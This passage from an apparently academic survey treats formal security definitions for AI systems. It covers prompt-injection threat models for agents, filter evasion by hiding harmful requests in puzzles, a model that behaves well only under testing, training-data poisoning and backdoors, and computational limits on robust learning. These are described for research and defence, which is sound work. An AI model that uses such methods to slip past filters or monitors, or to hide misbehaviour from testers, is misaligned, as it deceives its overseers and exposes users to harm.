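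When an agent reads web pages or email, the attacker may be the author of a page, and the user is then a victim. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as standard a threat model in which this attacker controls at least one source that the agent reads, knows the defences, and adapts to them, but does not control the model's weights. The attacker may get only one attempt per visit, but anyone who can buy access to the same agent can rehearse, so the bound on preparation should be as high as for the misuser. Villa and colleagues have no flag for an attacker who controls the context but not the prompt. A system that is secure in their game would also resist the page's author, but a system can lose the game because of prompts that no real user would send.

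For this attacker, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security without defining harm. It considers agents that fix a plan of tool calls before they read anything untrusted, and compares each with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker cannot use it to distinguish any two values of the user's private data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. For example, suppose a user lets an agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that tricks the agent into sending the calendar reveals nothing more than an ordinary request would. But if an email can make the agent add her password reset code, the agent is insecure, because an ordinary request would not reveal the code.

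Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The computer-checked proof covers every choice of which text the model obeys. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's obedience is fixed in advance. It needs no limit on computing power and allows no probability of failure. If replying to email is one of the revoked tools, the agent can no longer reply to an email after reading it. A monitor that blocks everything also meets the definition, so usefulness needs a separate test here too. The method does not help the chemistry company, whose problem is what the user asks for, not what leaks.

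An adversary can also be a process that selects inputs without anyone intending harm. A laboratory might connect the chemistry assistant to a program that rewrites questions thousands of times and keeps the versions whose suggested pesticides score highest for potency. The search favours toxic compounds and may find questions that no student would ask. The resource bound is easy to state because the laboratory knows how many candidates the program tried and how much computing it used. A definition that covers every adversary with that budget is stricter than necessary, since the program selects only for high scores and reaches a dangerous answer only if that answer also scores highly.

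Finally, the model itself may be the adversary if it behaves well under testing and badly elsewhere. Villa and colleagues exclude this case by defining security as protection against malicious actors other than the model. To include it, a definition has to treat the model as the attacker and the filters and permissions around it as the defender. The operator controls how much the model computes per reply and how much it can store between conversations, which gives a natural bound on the attacker. But a filter usually has less computing time than the model. In the main proof by Ball and colleagues, a prompt exploits this gap by hiding a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Human limits on skill or patience are also a poor guide to what a capable model can do. The defender can gain an advantage by drawing secret keys or choosing random spot checks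 after training, when they can no longer be built into the model.

### Every adversary or the likely ones

If a definition covers every adversary, the designer doesn't have to guess which inputs will occur. Attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose, but people who mean no harm can also change the input distribution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without trouble. That result may stop holding once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

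Some object that a definition covering every adversary is too strict. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that what matters is whether an attack is likely enough where people use the model, not whether one is possible. Restricting access may then work as well as making the model robust. Robustness can also reduce accuracy. Goodfellow compares an undefended image classifier with a defended one that makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. If all errors are equally bad, the defended model is the better choice only if at least about 7.1% of the images it receives are attacks.

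The definition also describes accidents badly, since a student who mistypes a question is not searching for a failure. An assistant that fails on a common typing error will harm far more honest users than one that fails only on a prompt that takes a week to find, but the definition may count both as insecure. To decide what to fix first, engineers need failure rates on ordinary use.

Smaller values of $t$ and $q$ answer part of this objection, because they limit the definition to plausible attackers. Beyond that, the choice between the stricter definition and an average failure rate depends on who selects the inputs. A laboratory that runs an assistant on a fixed set of routine questions can measure the average failure rate and rely on it. A company with a public assistant cannot, because one person can find a bad prompt and thousands can copy it. The stricter definition is right for nerve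 agents, where a single success could be a disaster, while an average is more useful for the accuracy of ordinary chemistry answers.

### Adversaries found by training

Developers often train a model against an attacker, and it is tempting to treat the result as security against attackers in general. Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, were explicit about the difference. They trained two neural networks, Alice and Bob, to communicate using a shared secret key while a third network, Eve, tried to read the messages. Alice and Bob were trained to minimise

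$$L_{AB}=L_B-\min_{E}L_E,$$

where $L_B$ is Bob's average error in recovering the message and $L_E$ is Eve's. In practice, they changed the second term to reward Alice and Bob when Eve did no better than guessing, since an Eve that got every bit wrong could become perfect by flipping its answers.

The minimum in this formula covers only Eves with one particular network design, which are far fewer adversaries than all efficient programs. Abadi and Andersen could not compute this minimum, so they alternated between training Alice and Bob on one batch of messages and training Eve on two. When training ended, they tested the finished system by training many new Eves against it. They acknowledged that their model of the adversary "avoids quantification" and gives "much weaker guarantees" than classical cryptography. The trained Eve typically recovered slightly more bits than guessing would, which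 is enough for cryptographers to reject a cipher.

Language model developers now use the same method on a large scale. According to La Malfa and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it trained an attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against a defender, and then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. When La Malfa and colleagues tested this kind of *self-play* on three smaller models, it made defenders more robust, including against harmful aims that had not appeared in training.

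In one special case, training against one attacker would give a guarantee against all of them. *MAGIC* (2026) proves that if the attacker and defender reach an exact equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its own strategy, every reply the defender might give to any prompt is safe. Roughly, if any prompt could draw an unsafe reply, the attacker could do better by using it. But nobody knows how to confirm that a large model has reached such an equilibrium, since that would require showing that no better attack exists. "Safe" is also defined by the training reward, which may differ from real harm. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the game rewards only safety, a defender that refuses everything is already optimal.

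### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different way to state a claim that covers every case. Their *guaranteed safe* AI system has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

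The adversary belongs in the world model. For each state and action, the world model can give a whole set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people this way, as a set of possible behaviours, with the verifier checking each one. If $E$ is this set, a guarantee for an AI system $\pi$ might read

$$\text{for every } e\in E:\qquad \Pr[\,\pi\text{ violates the specification in }e\,]\le\varepsilon .$$

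This has the same form as a security definition, with $E$ in place of the class of efficient adversaries. In one of their examples, an AI system translates programs from one language to another, and the world model includes what an attacker can and cannot do.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition puts no limit on an attacker's computing power, which matters if a system relies on cryptography. If $E$ contains every message an attacker might send, it also contains the one that includes the right key, and no cipher would meet the definition. The designer has to restrict $E$ to efficient attackers who don't know the key.

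A reduction assumes that a public mathematical problem is hard, while a guarantee of this kind assumes that the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps gives a real-world assurance of only $(1-\delta)^n$. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, the assurance is about 37%.

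A world model, however, allows a specification to cover consequences as well as text. Villa and colleagues' $\phi$ depends only on the prompt, context and result. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A $\phi$ for all useful and harmless behaviour would have to be at or near the top, while the chemistry company's panel of human judges is at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated attacks like those used to test language models reach level 4 or 5, and strong guarantees start at level 8.

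One proposal is to start with systems whose specifications are much simpler, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A company worried about nerve agents could similarly ask chemical suppliers to check every order against a list of ingredients. Whether an order contains a listed ingredient doesn't depend on what an AI assistant has told the customer.

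## Learning tasks in which only efficient attackers can be stopped

Limiting an attacker's computing time can matter if the attacker has to start from an unpredictable input. In image recognition, for example, the attacker might receive a photograph and have to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. The limit does not help protect a finished chemistry assistant, because a short program can store successful attack messages in advance.

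Let $h$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, $d$ a measure of distance between inputs, and $b$ the attacker's budget. An *adversarial example* is an input $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le b$ and $h(x')\ne y$. Theorists often use the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two strings differ. The usual measure of robustness is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example:

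$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\exists\,x' :\ d(x,x')\le b\ \text{ and }\ h(x')\ne y\,].$$

This is the success rate of an attacker with unlimited computing power, who finds every adversarial example that exists. An efficient attacker might do worse. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether that difference can ever protect a classifier, and defined it with a game:

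1. The challenger trains $h$ on random examples from $D$, then draws a fresh input $x$ with its label $y$.
2. The adversary receives both. It can query $h$ and draw more examples from $D$.
3. The adversary outputs $x'$. If it left the input unchanged, it wins if $h(x)\ne y$. If it changed the input, it wins if $d(x,x')\le b$ and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor $\star$.

The classifier can output $\star$ to signal that it has detected tampering. Outputting $\star$ on an untouched input counts as an error, so a classifier that always does so loses every game. The classifier is *computationally robust* with risk $R$ if every efficient adversary wins with probability at most $R(n)+\mathrm{negl}(n)$, where $R$ allows for ordinary mistakes. Because the challenger knows $y$, it can run the game without human judges, so anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by playing the game.

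### A classifier protected by signatures

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier $h$ that has a low ordinary error rate $\alpha$ but that an attacker can usually fool by changing $b$ bits. They then modify the task so that each input carries a digital signature, the public-key counterpart of a MAC. Only the holder of a secret signing key can produce signatures, but anyone with the matching verification key can check them.

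If one key signed every image, the learner would need the verification key as well as the examples. Garg and colleagues don't allow extra information, because it could just as well be a robust classifier. In their task, each example therefore has its own fresh key pair and includes the verification key $vk$. The example stores $vk$ in an error-correcting code, so the key can be recovered after a limited number of changes. Without this protection, an attacker could replace $vk$ with its own key and sign anything.

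An input then has the form $(x,\sigma,[vk])$, where $\sigma$ is the signature and $[vk]$ is the encoded key. The classifier decodes $vk$ and checks whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $x$. It outputs $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and $\star$ otherwise.

Suppose $x$ is a small greyscale image of 6,272 bits, the signature has 512 bits, and the encoded key has 100,000 bits. The code can repair changes to any 10,000 bits of the encoded key. Under the theorem, the attacker may change 10,000 bits in total, which is enough to replace the whole image and the signature. An efficient attacker still gains almost nothing, because the decoder undoes any changes to the key. Replacing the signature with another valid one for the same image does not change the label, and the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for a different image.

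The proof is a reduction. A would-be forger receives a verification key, draws an image, requests one signature on it, assembles the input and runs the attacker on it. If the attacker wins with a changed image, its output contains a forged signature. Therefore

$$\Pr[A\text{ wins}]\;\le\;\alpha+\Pr[\text{forgery}]\;\le\;\alpha+\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

An unlimited attacker finds a nearby image that $h$ misclassifies and then tries every possible signature until one is valid. If changing five bits of the image is enough to make $h$ misclassify it, this attacker needs to change at most 517 bits in total.

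Some systems, such as a car reading a traffic sign, have to choose a label and cannot raise an alarm instead. For such systems, Garg and colleagues constructed a second task with two labels. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 carry copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes more changes than it is allowed to make. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging only one signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can do this and so defeats the classifier on half of all inputs, but an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of success.

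These tasks are the first proof that computational hardness can help defend against attacks. But the protection in the first task comes entirely from the signature, and the image classifier inside is no harder to fool than before. A camera that signed its photographs would create similar conditions in practice, but it would not stop someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign, because the camera would sign the picture of the altered sign.

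### What such a gap implies

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose an efficient program can draw examples and check distances, efficient attackers win with probability at most $\alpha$, and unlimited attackers win with probability at least $\beta$. If $\beta-\alpha$ is at least $1/p$ for some polynomial $p$, then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average.

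One can generate such a problem by training $h$, drawing $x$ and $y$, and asking for an adversarial example within the budget. A solution exists with probability at least $\beta$, but an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most $\alpha$. The gap may be small, so the proof widens it by bundling many of these problems and requiring solutions to a fraction $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ of them. Almost every bundle is solvable, but an efficient algorithm that solved bundles too reliably could also solve a single problem hidden among others with probability above $\alpha$. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once then makes the success probability of every efficient algorithm negligible.

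This conclusion is stronger than P ≠ NP, which requires only that some instances be hard. Proving such a gap without an assumption would therefore prove P ≠ NP. The converse does not yield one-way functions, which would let someone generate a hard puzzle together with its solution, because here the person who generates the puzzle may not know the solution. Garg and colleagues left open whether the gap implies one-way functions.

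### Inputs made of independent parts

Computational hardness gives no protection in a large family of tasks that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* Each input in these tasks has $n$ parts drawn independently, such as $n$ random bits, and the distance between two inputs is the number of parts that differ. Mathematicians already knew that almost every such input lies close to any set with noticeable probability. For example, the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses is usually within a few multiples of $\sqrt n$ of its average, so turning over that many coins is nearly always enough to move from above the average to below it. If a classifier errs on a noticeable share of inputs, almost every input is therefore near an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find such an error efficiently.

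Their attack goes through the input one part at a time. It estimates the probability of ending in an error if the remaining parts were drawn afresh, by trying many random completions. It replaces a part if another value would raise this probability noticeably, or if the present value would lower it noticeably. To raise the error rate from $\mu$ to $\rho$, the attack changes on average at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

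parts. Going from 1% to 99% takes up to about $460\sqrt n$ changes. With a million parts, that is 460,000, or nearly half of the input, and with fewer than about 212,000 parts the bound exceeds $n$ and says nothing.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) greatly improved the bound by basing the attack on ratios of probabilities instead of differences. An idealised version with access to the exact probabilities changes at most $\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\mu)}$ parts on average, or about 3,000 out of a million when $\mu$ is 1%. The practical version works for any non-negligible initial error, and the number of changes it makes is within a constant factor of the best that an attacker with unlimited computing power can guarantee.

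Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that their attack runs in polynomial time, but their bound grows as $n^{12}$, so with 1,000 parts it exceeds $10^{36}$ steps. The attacker also needs a way to look up the correct label of any input it tries. However, an attack that seems to need a lot of computation can be a poor guide to the work factor, because a different attack may need much less. Etesami and colleagues prove that attacks that test only inputs near the original can need exponentially many queries, while their attack, which also samples distant inputs, needs polynomially many.

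The result doesn't contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on the image and the key that accompany it. If all the parts of an input are independent, none of them can authenticate the others.

The examples in a training set, unlike the pixels in a photograph, are usually drawn independently, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody apply the same algorithm to *poisoning*, in which the attacker changes the training data. For any distribution of examples, an efficient attacker who replaces about $\sqrt m$ of $m$ examples with other correctly labelled ones can raise the probability of a chosen mistake from any constant to nearly 1. The attack has to rerun the learning algorithm very many times, which would take an impractical amount of computation for a large model.

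### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find

The defender's computing power is limited too. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data are sufficient but the computation is infeasible, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper gives evidence against the second. If a robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only with $\log N$, although searching through the candidates may take exponential time.

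They also constructed a task in which the computation is infeasible, but their proof covers only algorithms that learn from statistical averages of the data, which include most standard training methods. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient learners, using the assumption behind Goldwasser and Micali's encryption. One class consists of random strings, and the other consists of a generator's outputs, which only someone who knows two secret primes can recognise. Each input also has an extra bit that reveals its class. A learner can classify ordinary inputs by reading this bit, but if an attacker changes it, the learner has to recognise the generator's output.

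Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out a weakness in this example. Knowing the primes gives an efficient classifier that tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, because it has to try every combination of possible changes. They constructed a stronger example from an error-correcting code and a pseudorandom function $F_k$ with a one-bit output. The two classes are

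$$(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(r,\,F_k(r)))\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(r,\,1-F_k(r))),$$

where $r$ is a random string. Someone who knows $k$ can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and compare the result with $F_k(r)$. This works even if the attacker changes an eighth of the bits. The learner sees examples but not $k$. Once the attacker erases the first bit, the learner has to predict $F_k$ on a new string, and no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable, as the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, because if P equalled NP, an efficient program could learn any reasonable class of rules.

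Limiting the attacker's computation does not help here, because the same one-bit change defeats every classifier an efficient learner could produce. The learner lacks the secret key in this task, rather than the attacker as in the signature task. If a function that is hard to compute on average replaces $F_k$, no efficient robust classifier exists at all, although an inefficient one does.

Garg and colleagues combined the two ideas by adding signatures to a task of this kind. In the resulting task, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that resists attackers with unlimited computing power, but a simple classifier that checks the signature and reads the revealing bit stops every efficient attacker.

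### Robust learning or new cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse for the learner's side. It concerns tasks for which an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find one. After an attacker alters the examples of both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the classes apart, so their altered distributions must be very different, but no efficient program can distinguish them from examples alone. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function. If the task has certain additional properties, it even yields a weak form of public-key encryption.

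They call this a "win-win" result, since either someone can learn robust classifiers efficiently or cryptographers gain a new source of hard problems. They would be very surprised if image recognition turned out to contain public-key encryption. Their optimistic reading is that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient way to learn it exists too and nobody has found it yet. (*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) draws a similar dichotomy, with an attack that works across models in place of the cryptography.)

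The optimistic reading goes further than the theorem because, as Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of a hard task is demanding. It requires a single efficient attacker to reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. In practice, attackers of image classifiers often tailor their changes to the classifier, and the better defences keep some accuracy. Robust image recognition could therefore be infeasible to learn and still not provide any cryptography.

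The theorem also needs hardness on average over a family of tasks. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) makes the related point that, for learning in general, one worst-case rule is enough to make a learner fail, but cryptography requires typical rules to do so. Recognising everyday objects is closer to a single fixed task. If a robust classifier exists for that task, some program contains it and can output it without learning anything, much as some short program contains a collision for a fixed hash function.

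### The size of the model

Limits on computation can also affect how large a model has to be. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) starts with a task whose labels depend on a hidden string $P$ of $\alpha$ bits. To predict the labels, a model has to store about $\alpha$ bits. If a pseudorandom generator produced $P$ from a seed of $\lambda$ bits, an unlimited learner could find the seed and store only that. An efficient learner cannot distinguish $P$ from a random string, so its model still needs about $\alpha$ parameters. In a variant of the task, an efficient learner needs a larger number of parameters, $\beta$, for its model to be robust. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be as far apart as $\lambda^5$ and $\lambda^{10}$, or $10^{10}$ and $10^{20}$ parameters when $\lambda=100$, ignoring constant factors.

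Limiting the attacker's computing power can reduce the required model size again. In another task from Garg and colleagues, each input contains a signed copy of its label and a second copy masked with $P$. Against efficient attackers, a model of constant size can rely on the signed copy. An unlimited attacker can forge that copy, so the model has to store $P$ to read the masked one. Garg and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anything similar happens in real-world problems.

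### How far natural data resemble these tasks

Photographs fit neither side of the theory well, because they do not carry signatures and their neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

Garg and colleagues suggested in a 2019 paper that even the best efficient search might miss many adversarial examples, because the number of ways to alter a large input is exponential. Methods that certify robustness assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, and might prove better bounds if they considered only efficient attackers. So far, though, published attacks on image classifiers have been so fast that they give little sign that finding adversarial examples is hard in the cryptographic sense.

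Natural data also lack an agreed measure of a small change. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, but the photograph looks almost the same to a person. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, constructed a task with $n$ features in which a model of size $\ell$ is robust if the learner knows the measure of distance during training. If the attacker instead chooses the measure from an agreed set after training, an efficient attacker can fool every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than about $n\ell/2$. A robust model then essentially has to store its training data.

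Recent work has not produced a natural example of Garg and colleagues' gap. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) comes closest to finding cryptographic hardness inside networks. It presents some networks as functions for which collisions, or different inputs with the same output, may be hard to find. However, the evidence concerns simple networks with unusual, oscillating activation functions, and an adversarial example requires two similar inputs with different outputs. On the learner's side, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) still describes robust learning as a major challenge and identifies efficient use of data and of computational subroutines as its two fundamental problems.

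A *backdoor* is a secret rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs the attacker can recognise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that an attacker cannot use computational hardness to hide a backdoor installed by adding examples to the training data. The victim's training algorithm has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with enough suitably labelled examples can learn it efficiently too. In practice, the defender may not have such examples, since labelling them requires knowing which inputs trigger the backdoor.

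## How much more computing power an attacker or defender needs

A definition that requires only polynomial running time does not distinguish an attacker with the defender's computing power from one with the square of that amount, since both count as efficient. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (revised October 2026), Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser and Anastasiia Struss set a separate limit for each side and ask when the side with the higher limit wins. They measure computing power by the number of logic gates in the circuit that carries out the computation, which is close to the computation's running time.

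This setting differs from earlier work on robust learning. The attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered natural one, so the setting needs no measure of distance between inputs. The defender may flag suspicious inputs as well as answer them. A challenger draws the task at random from a known family, and both sides learn about it only through examples. The task is random because, if it were fixed, some circuit would have the answers stored in it.

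### Who moves first

In an *adversarial defence*, the defender moves first:

1. The defender, a circuit of size $S_B$, learns from examples. It publishes a model $f$ that is accurate on natural inputs and a rule $R$ for flagging inputs, but keeps the random bits that $R$ uses secret.
2. An attacker of size $S_A$ studies $f$ and $R$ and submits an input $x$.
3. The defender answers with $f(x)$ and applies the rule.

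The defence succeeds if, for every attacker of size $S_A$,

$$\Pr[f(x)\text{ is wrong}]<e\quad\text{or}\quad\big|\Pr[R\text{ flags }x]-\Pr[R\text{ flags a natural input}]\big|\ge g .$$

In a *transferable attack*, the attacker first submits $x$ without seeing any model, and the defender can study $x$ before answering. The attack succeeds if every defender of size $S_B$ answers wrongly with probability at least $e'$ and flags $x$ with a probability that differs by less than $g'$ from its probability of flagging a natural input.

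An *active defence* starts like an adversarial defence, with a published model and rule. But after $x$ arrives, the defender gets a further budget and can compute a new answer instead of using $f(x)$.

A defender can answer every attack wrongly and still meet the second condition for a defence, as long as the attacks make $R$ flag inputs more or less often. An operator who noticed the change would know that something was wrong, but not necessarily which inputs to reject.

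If a task has no transferable attack, then every attack has some defender that withstands it. As with ciphers, this is weaker than having one defender that withstands every attack. A company needs the stronger guarantee because it has to deploy a defender before it knows which attack will come. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others. A player who has to commit first can avoid losing on average only by choosing at random.

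### An attack or a defence for every classification task

Suppose that a learner of size roughly $\sqrt S$ can learn a task with two labels to an error rate $\varepsilon$ below 4%. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that at least one of the following then exists, ignoring logarithmic factors and the cost of running the published model:

- a transferable attack of size $S$ that works against every defender of size $\sqrt S$;
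- an adversarial defence of size $S$ that works against every attacker of size $\sqrt S$.

The winning side therefore needs about the square of the other side's budget. The theorem doesn't determine which side wins on a given task.

The proof treats the contest as a game on an enormous table, where each row is an attacker of size about $\sqrt S$ and each column is a defender of about the same size. Each entry is a score that the defender wants to raise and the attacker wants to lower. The score combines the defender's chance of answering correctly with its ability to tell the attack from natural inputs. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a *value*. The attacker can keep the average score from rising above this value, whatever the defender does, by choosing rows at random in the right proportions. The defender can likewise keep it from falling below the value by randomising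 over columns, so moving first is no longer a disadvantage.

The best random choice may involve a vast number of circuits, but a single circuit has to carry it out. Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that a uniform choice among $k$ circuits does almost as well, where $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of opposing circuits. There are about $2^{s\log s}$ circuits of size $s$, so $k$ is about $s\log s$. A circuit that contains $k$ circuits of this size has size about $s^2\log s$, which explains the square in the theorem.

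If the value of the game is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender has a mixture that does well against every small attacker, but an adversarial defence must publish its model before the attack. The defender therefore publishes the model $f$ that the small learner produced and puts the mixture inside the flagging rule $R$. A secret coin toss decides whether $R$ flags the inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or those on which the mixture disagrees with $f$. An attacker that makes $f$ wrong where the mixture is right causes extra disagreements, which change the flag rate. The proof already covers attackers that read $f$, because the learner is small enough for an attacker in the table to run it.

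### How strong the guarantees are

When the natural error rate is $\varepsilon=1\%$, the transferable attack makes every smaller defender wrong on at least 10% of the attacker's inputs, so a defender may still answer up to 90% of them correctly. The adversarial defence either errs on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate that differs from its rate on natural inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the defence flags about half of natural inputs, an operator would need hundreds of millions of inputs to detect a difference of 0.005 percentage points.

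These figures are far from negligible, and a better learner does not solve the problem because the thresholds all shrink together. If the learner's error rate on natural inputs is $\varepsilon$, the general bounds are $10\varepsilon$ for the attack, and $25\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2/2$ for the defence. To guarantee an error rate below one in a million under attack, the learner would first have to reach an error rate of 4 in 100 million on natural inputs. Even then, the defence could instead satisfy the definition by shifting its flag rate by $8\times10^{-16}$.

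The quadratic relation also leaves out a large constant. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, by the formulas in the proof, the mixture can contain up to about 800 million times $\ln N$ circuits, where $N$ is the number of opposing circuits. The theorem also covers only about half of all input lengths, because the attack might exist at some lengths and the defence at others. A cryptographic definition has to hold at every length beyond some point.

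The theorem is still much stronger than its predecessor. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved that every learning task has at least one of a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a *watermark*, a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner recognise a copy. Their kind of watermark yields a transferable attack, so the three options reduce to two. The table compares the guarantees for two choices of the attack's minimum error. The figures for the newer theorem assume a natural error rate of 1%.

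| Theorem | Attack: minimum error | Attack: flag-rate difference below | Defence: error below | Or flag-rate difference of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Głuch and colleagues | 21% | 58% | 92% | almost 0 |
| Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss | 21% | 2% | 54% | 0.1% |
| Głuch and colleagues | 10% | 80% | 44% | almost 0 |
| Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss | 10% | 1% | 25% | 0.005% |

Most of the improvement is in the attack. An attack whose flag rate may differ from the natural rate by 58 or 80 percentage points is hardly hidden, whereas a difference of 1 or 2 points would be difficult to notice. The defences remain weak, because their error bounds of 54% and 92% on the attacker's inputs are worse than the 50% error rate of guessing between two labels.

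On some tasks, an attacker can succeed without more computing power than the defender. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct one from public-key encryption. A natural input consists of a public key, a bit $y$ and an encryption of $y$, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A learner can therefore read the label from $y$. The attacker encrypts a random bit and writes an unrelated random bit next to it. Anyone who could label this input noticeably better than chance, or tell it from a natural one, could break the encryption. Every efficient defender is therefore wrong with probability at least $\tfrac12-\mathrm{negl}(n)$ on the attacker's inputs, and flags them at a rate negligibly different from the rate for natural inputs. The attacker's advantage comes from the defender not having the decryption key.

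In another task, the defender wins however much computing power the attacker has. The inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 for numbers at or above a hidden threshold and 0 for the rest. After seeing enough examples, the defender knows that the threshold lies between the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. It flags every input in this interval and knows the correct label for every other input. If the learner is 99% certain to reach an error rate of 1%, at most 3% of natural inputs fall in the interval on average. An attacker who causes errors 10% of the time must therefore raise the flag rate by at least 7 percentage points.

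### Questions with many correct answers

Language models usually face tasks with more than one correct answer, and the proof fails for these tasks. When two classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, but two different replies to a request for a poem can both be good. A disagreement between the mixture and $f$ therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. The defender also can't check the reply directly, because it has only seen examples of valid answers.

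Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a generative task with neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence, which shows that the gap exists. The task uses a long calculation that nobody can speed up much by running parts of it in parallel. A question at level $\ell$ gives the state of the calculation after $\ell$ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is any state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps later, again with a proof. Natural questions are nearly always easy, since level $\ell$ occurs with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Half of the questions are encrypted so that the defender can compute on them without learning their level.

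A defender with a training budget of $S$ can carry out the calculation for roughly $S$ steps and store some of the states in its model. That is ample for natural questions, but an attacker can find a harder one as follows:

1. The attacker starts with an easy question and asks the model for an answer.
2. It checks the answer and submits it as the next question, encrypted under a key that the attacker holds.
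3. It repeats this until the model fails, and then submits a fresh encryption of the question that defeated it.

Each valid answer advances the calculation by at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps, so about two million answers are enough to reach level one trillion. If the model never failed, the attacker would soon hold a state that neither side had the budget to compute, so the model must fail after not much more than $\sqrt S$ rounds. To match the natural mix, the attacker submits the hard question half of the time and an ordinary unencrypted one otherwise. The model fails on the hard question at least half of the time, so its overall error rate is about one quarter or more, and the flag rates differ negligibly. The attacker's total budget can be smaller than the defender's.

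An active defender wins easily by taking the state in the question and running the calculation for another $\sqrt\ell$ steps, on the encrypted state if necessary. An attacker whose budget is a constant multiple of $S$ can't produce a valid question far beyond level $S$, so the active defender needs only slightly more than $\sqrt S$ steps and has a negligible chance of error. It needs so few steps because it answers only the question it receives, whereas the published model has to be prepared in advance for every question the attacker might find.

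This also rules out a transferable attack. The active defender does not use its trained model when it answers, so the answering step is itself a small defender, and no attacker of size about $S$ can fool it. The ratio between their compute budgets is slightly less than quadratic. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss leave open whether the dichotomy holds for generative tasks at a quadratic gap, and whether it can fail for classification tasks at a smaller gap.

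Classification has no such separation between fixed and active defences, because a defender can move the extra computation into the flagging rule and detect an error whenever the result differs from $f(x)$.

A second task replaces steps of calculation with digital signatures, which the defender can get only from examples. A model trained on $K$ examples fails, but a defender that draws about $\sqrt K$ fresh examples after seeing the question succeeds against attackers limited to $K/4$ examples. Extra data drawn at that point can therefore help as extra computation does.

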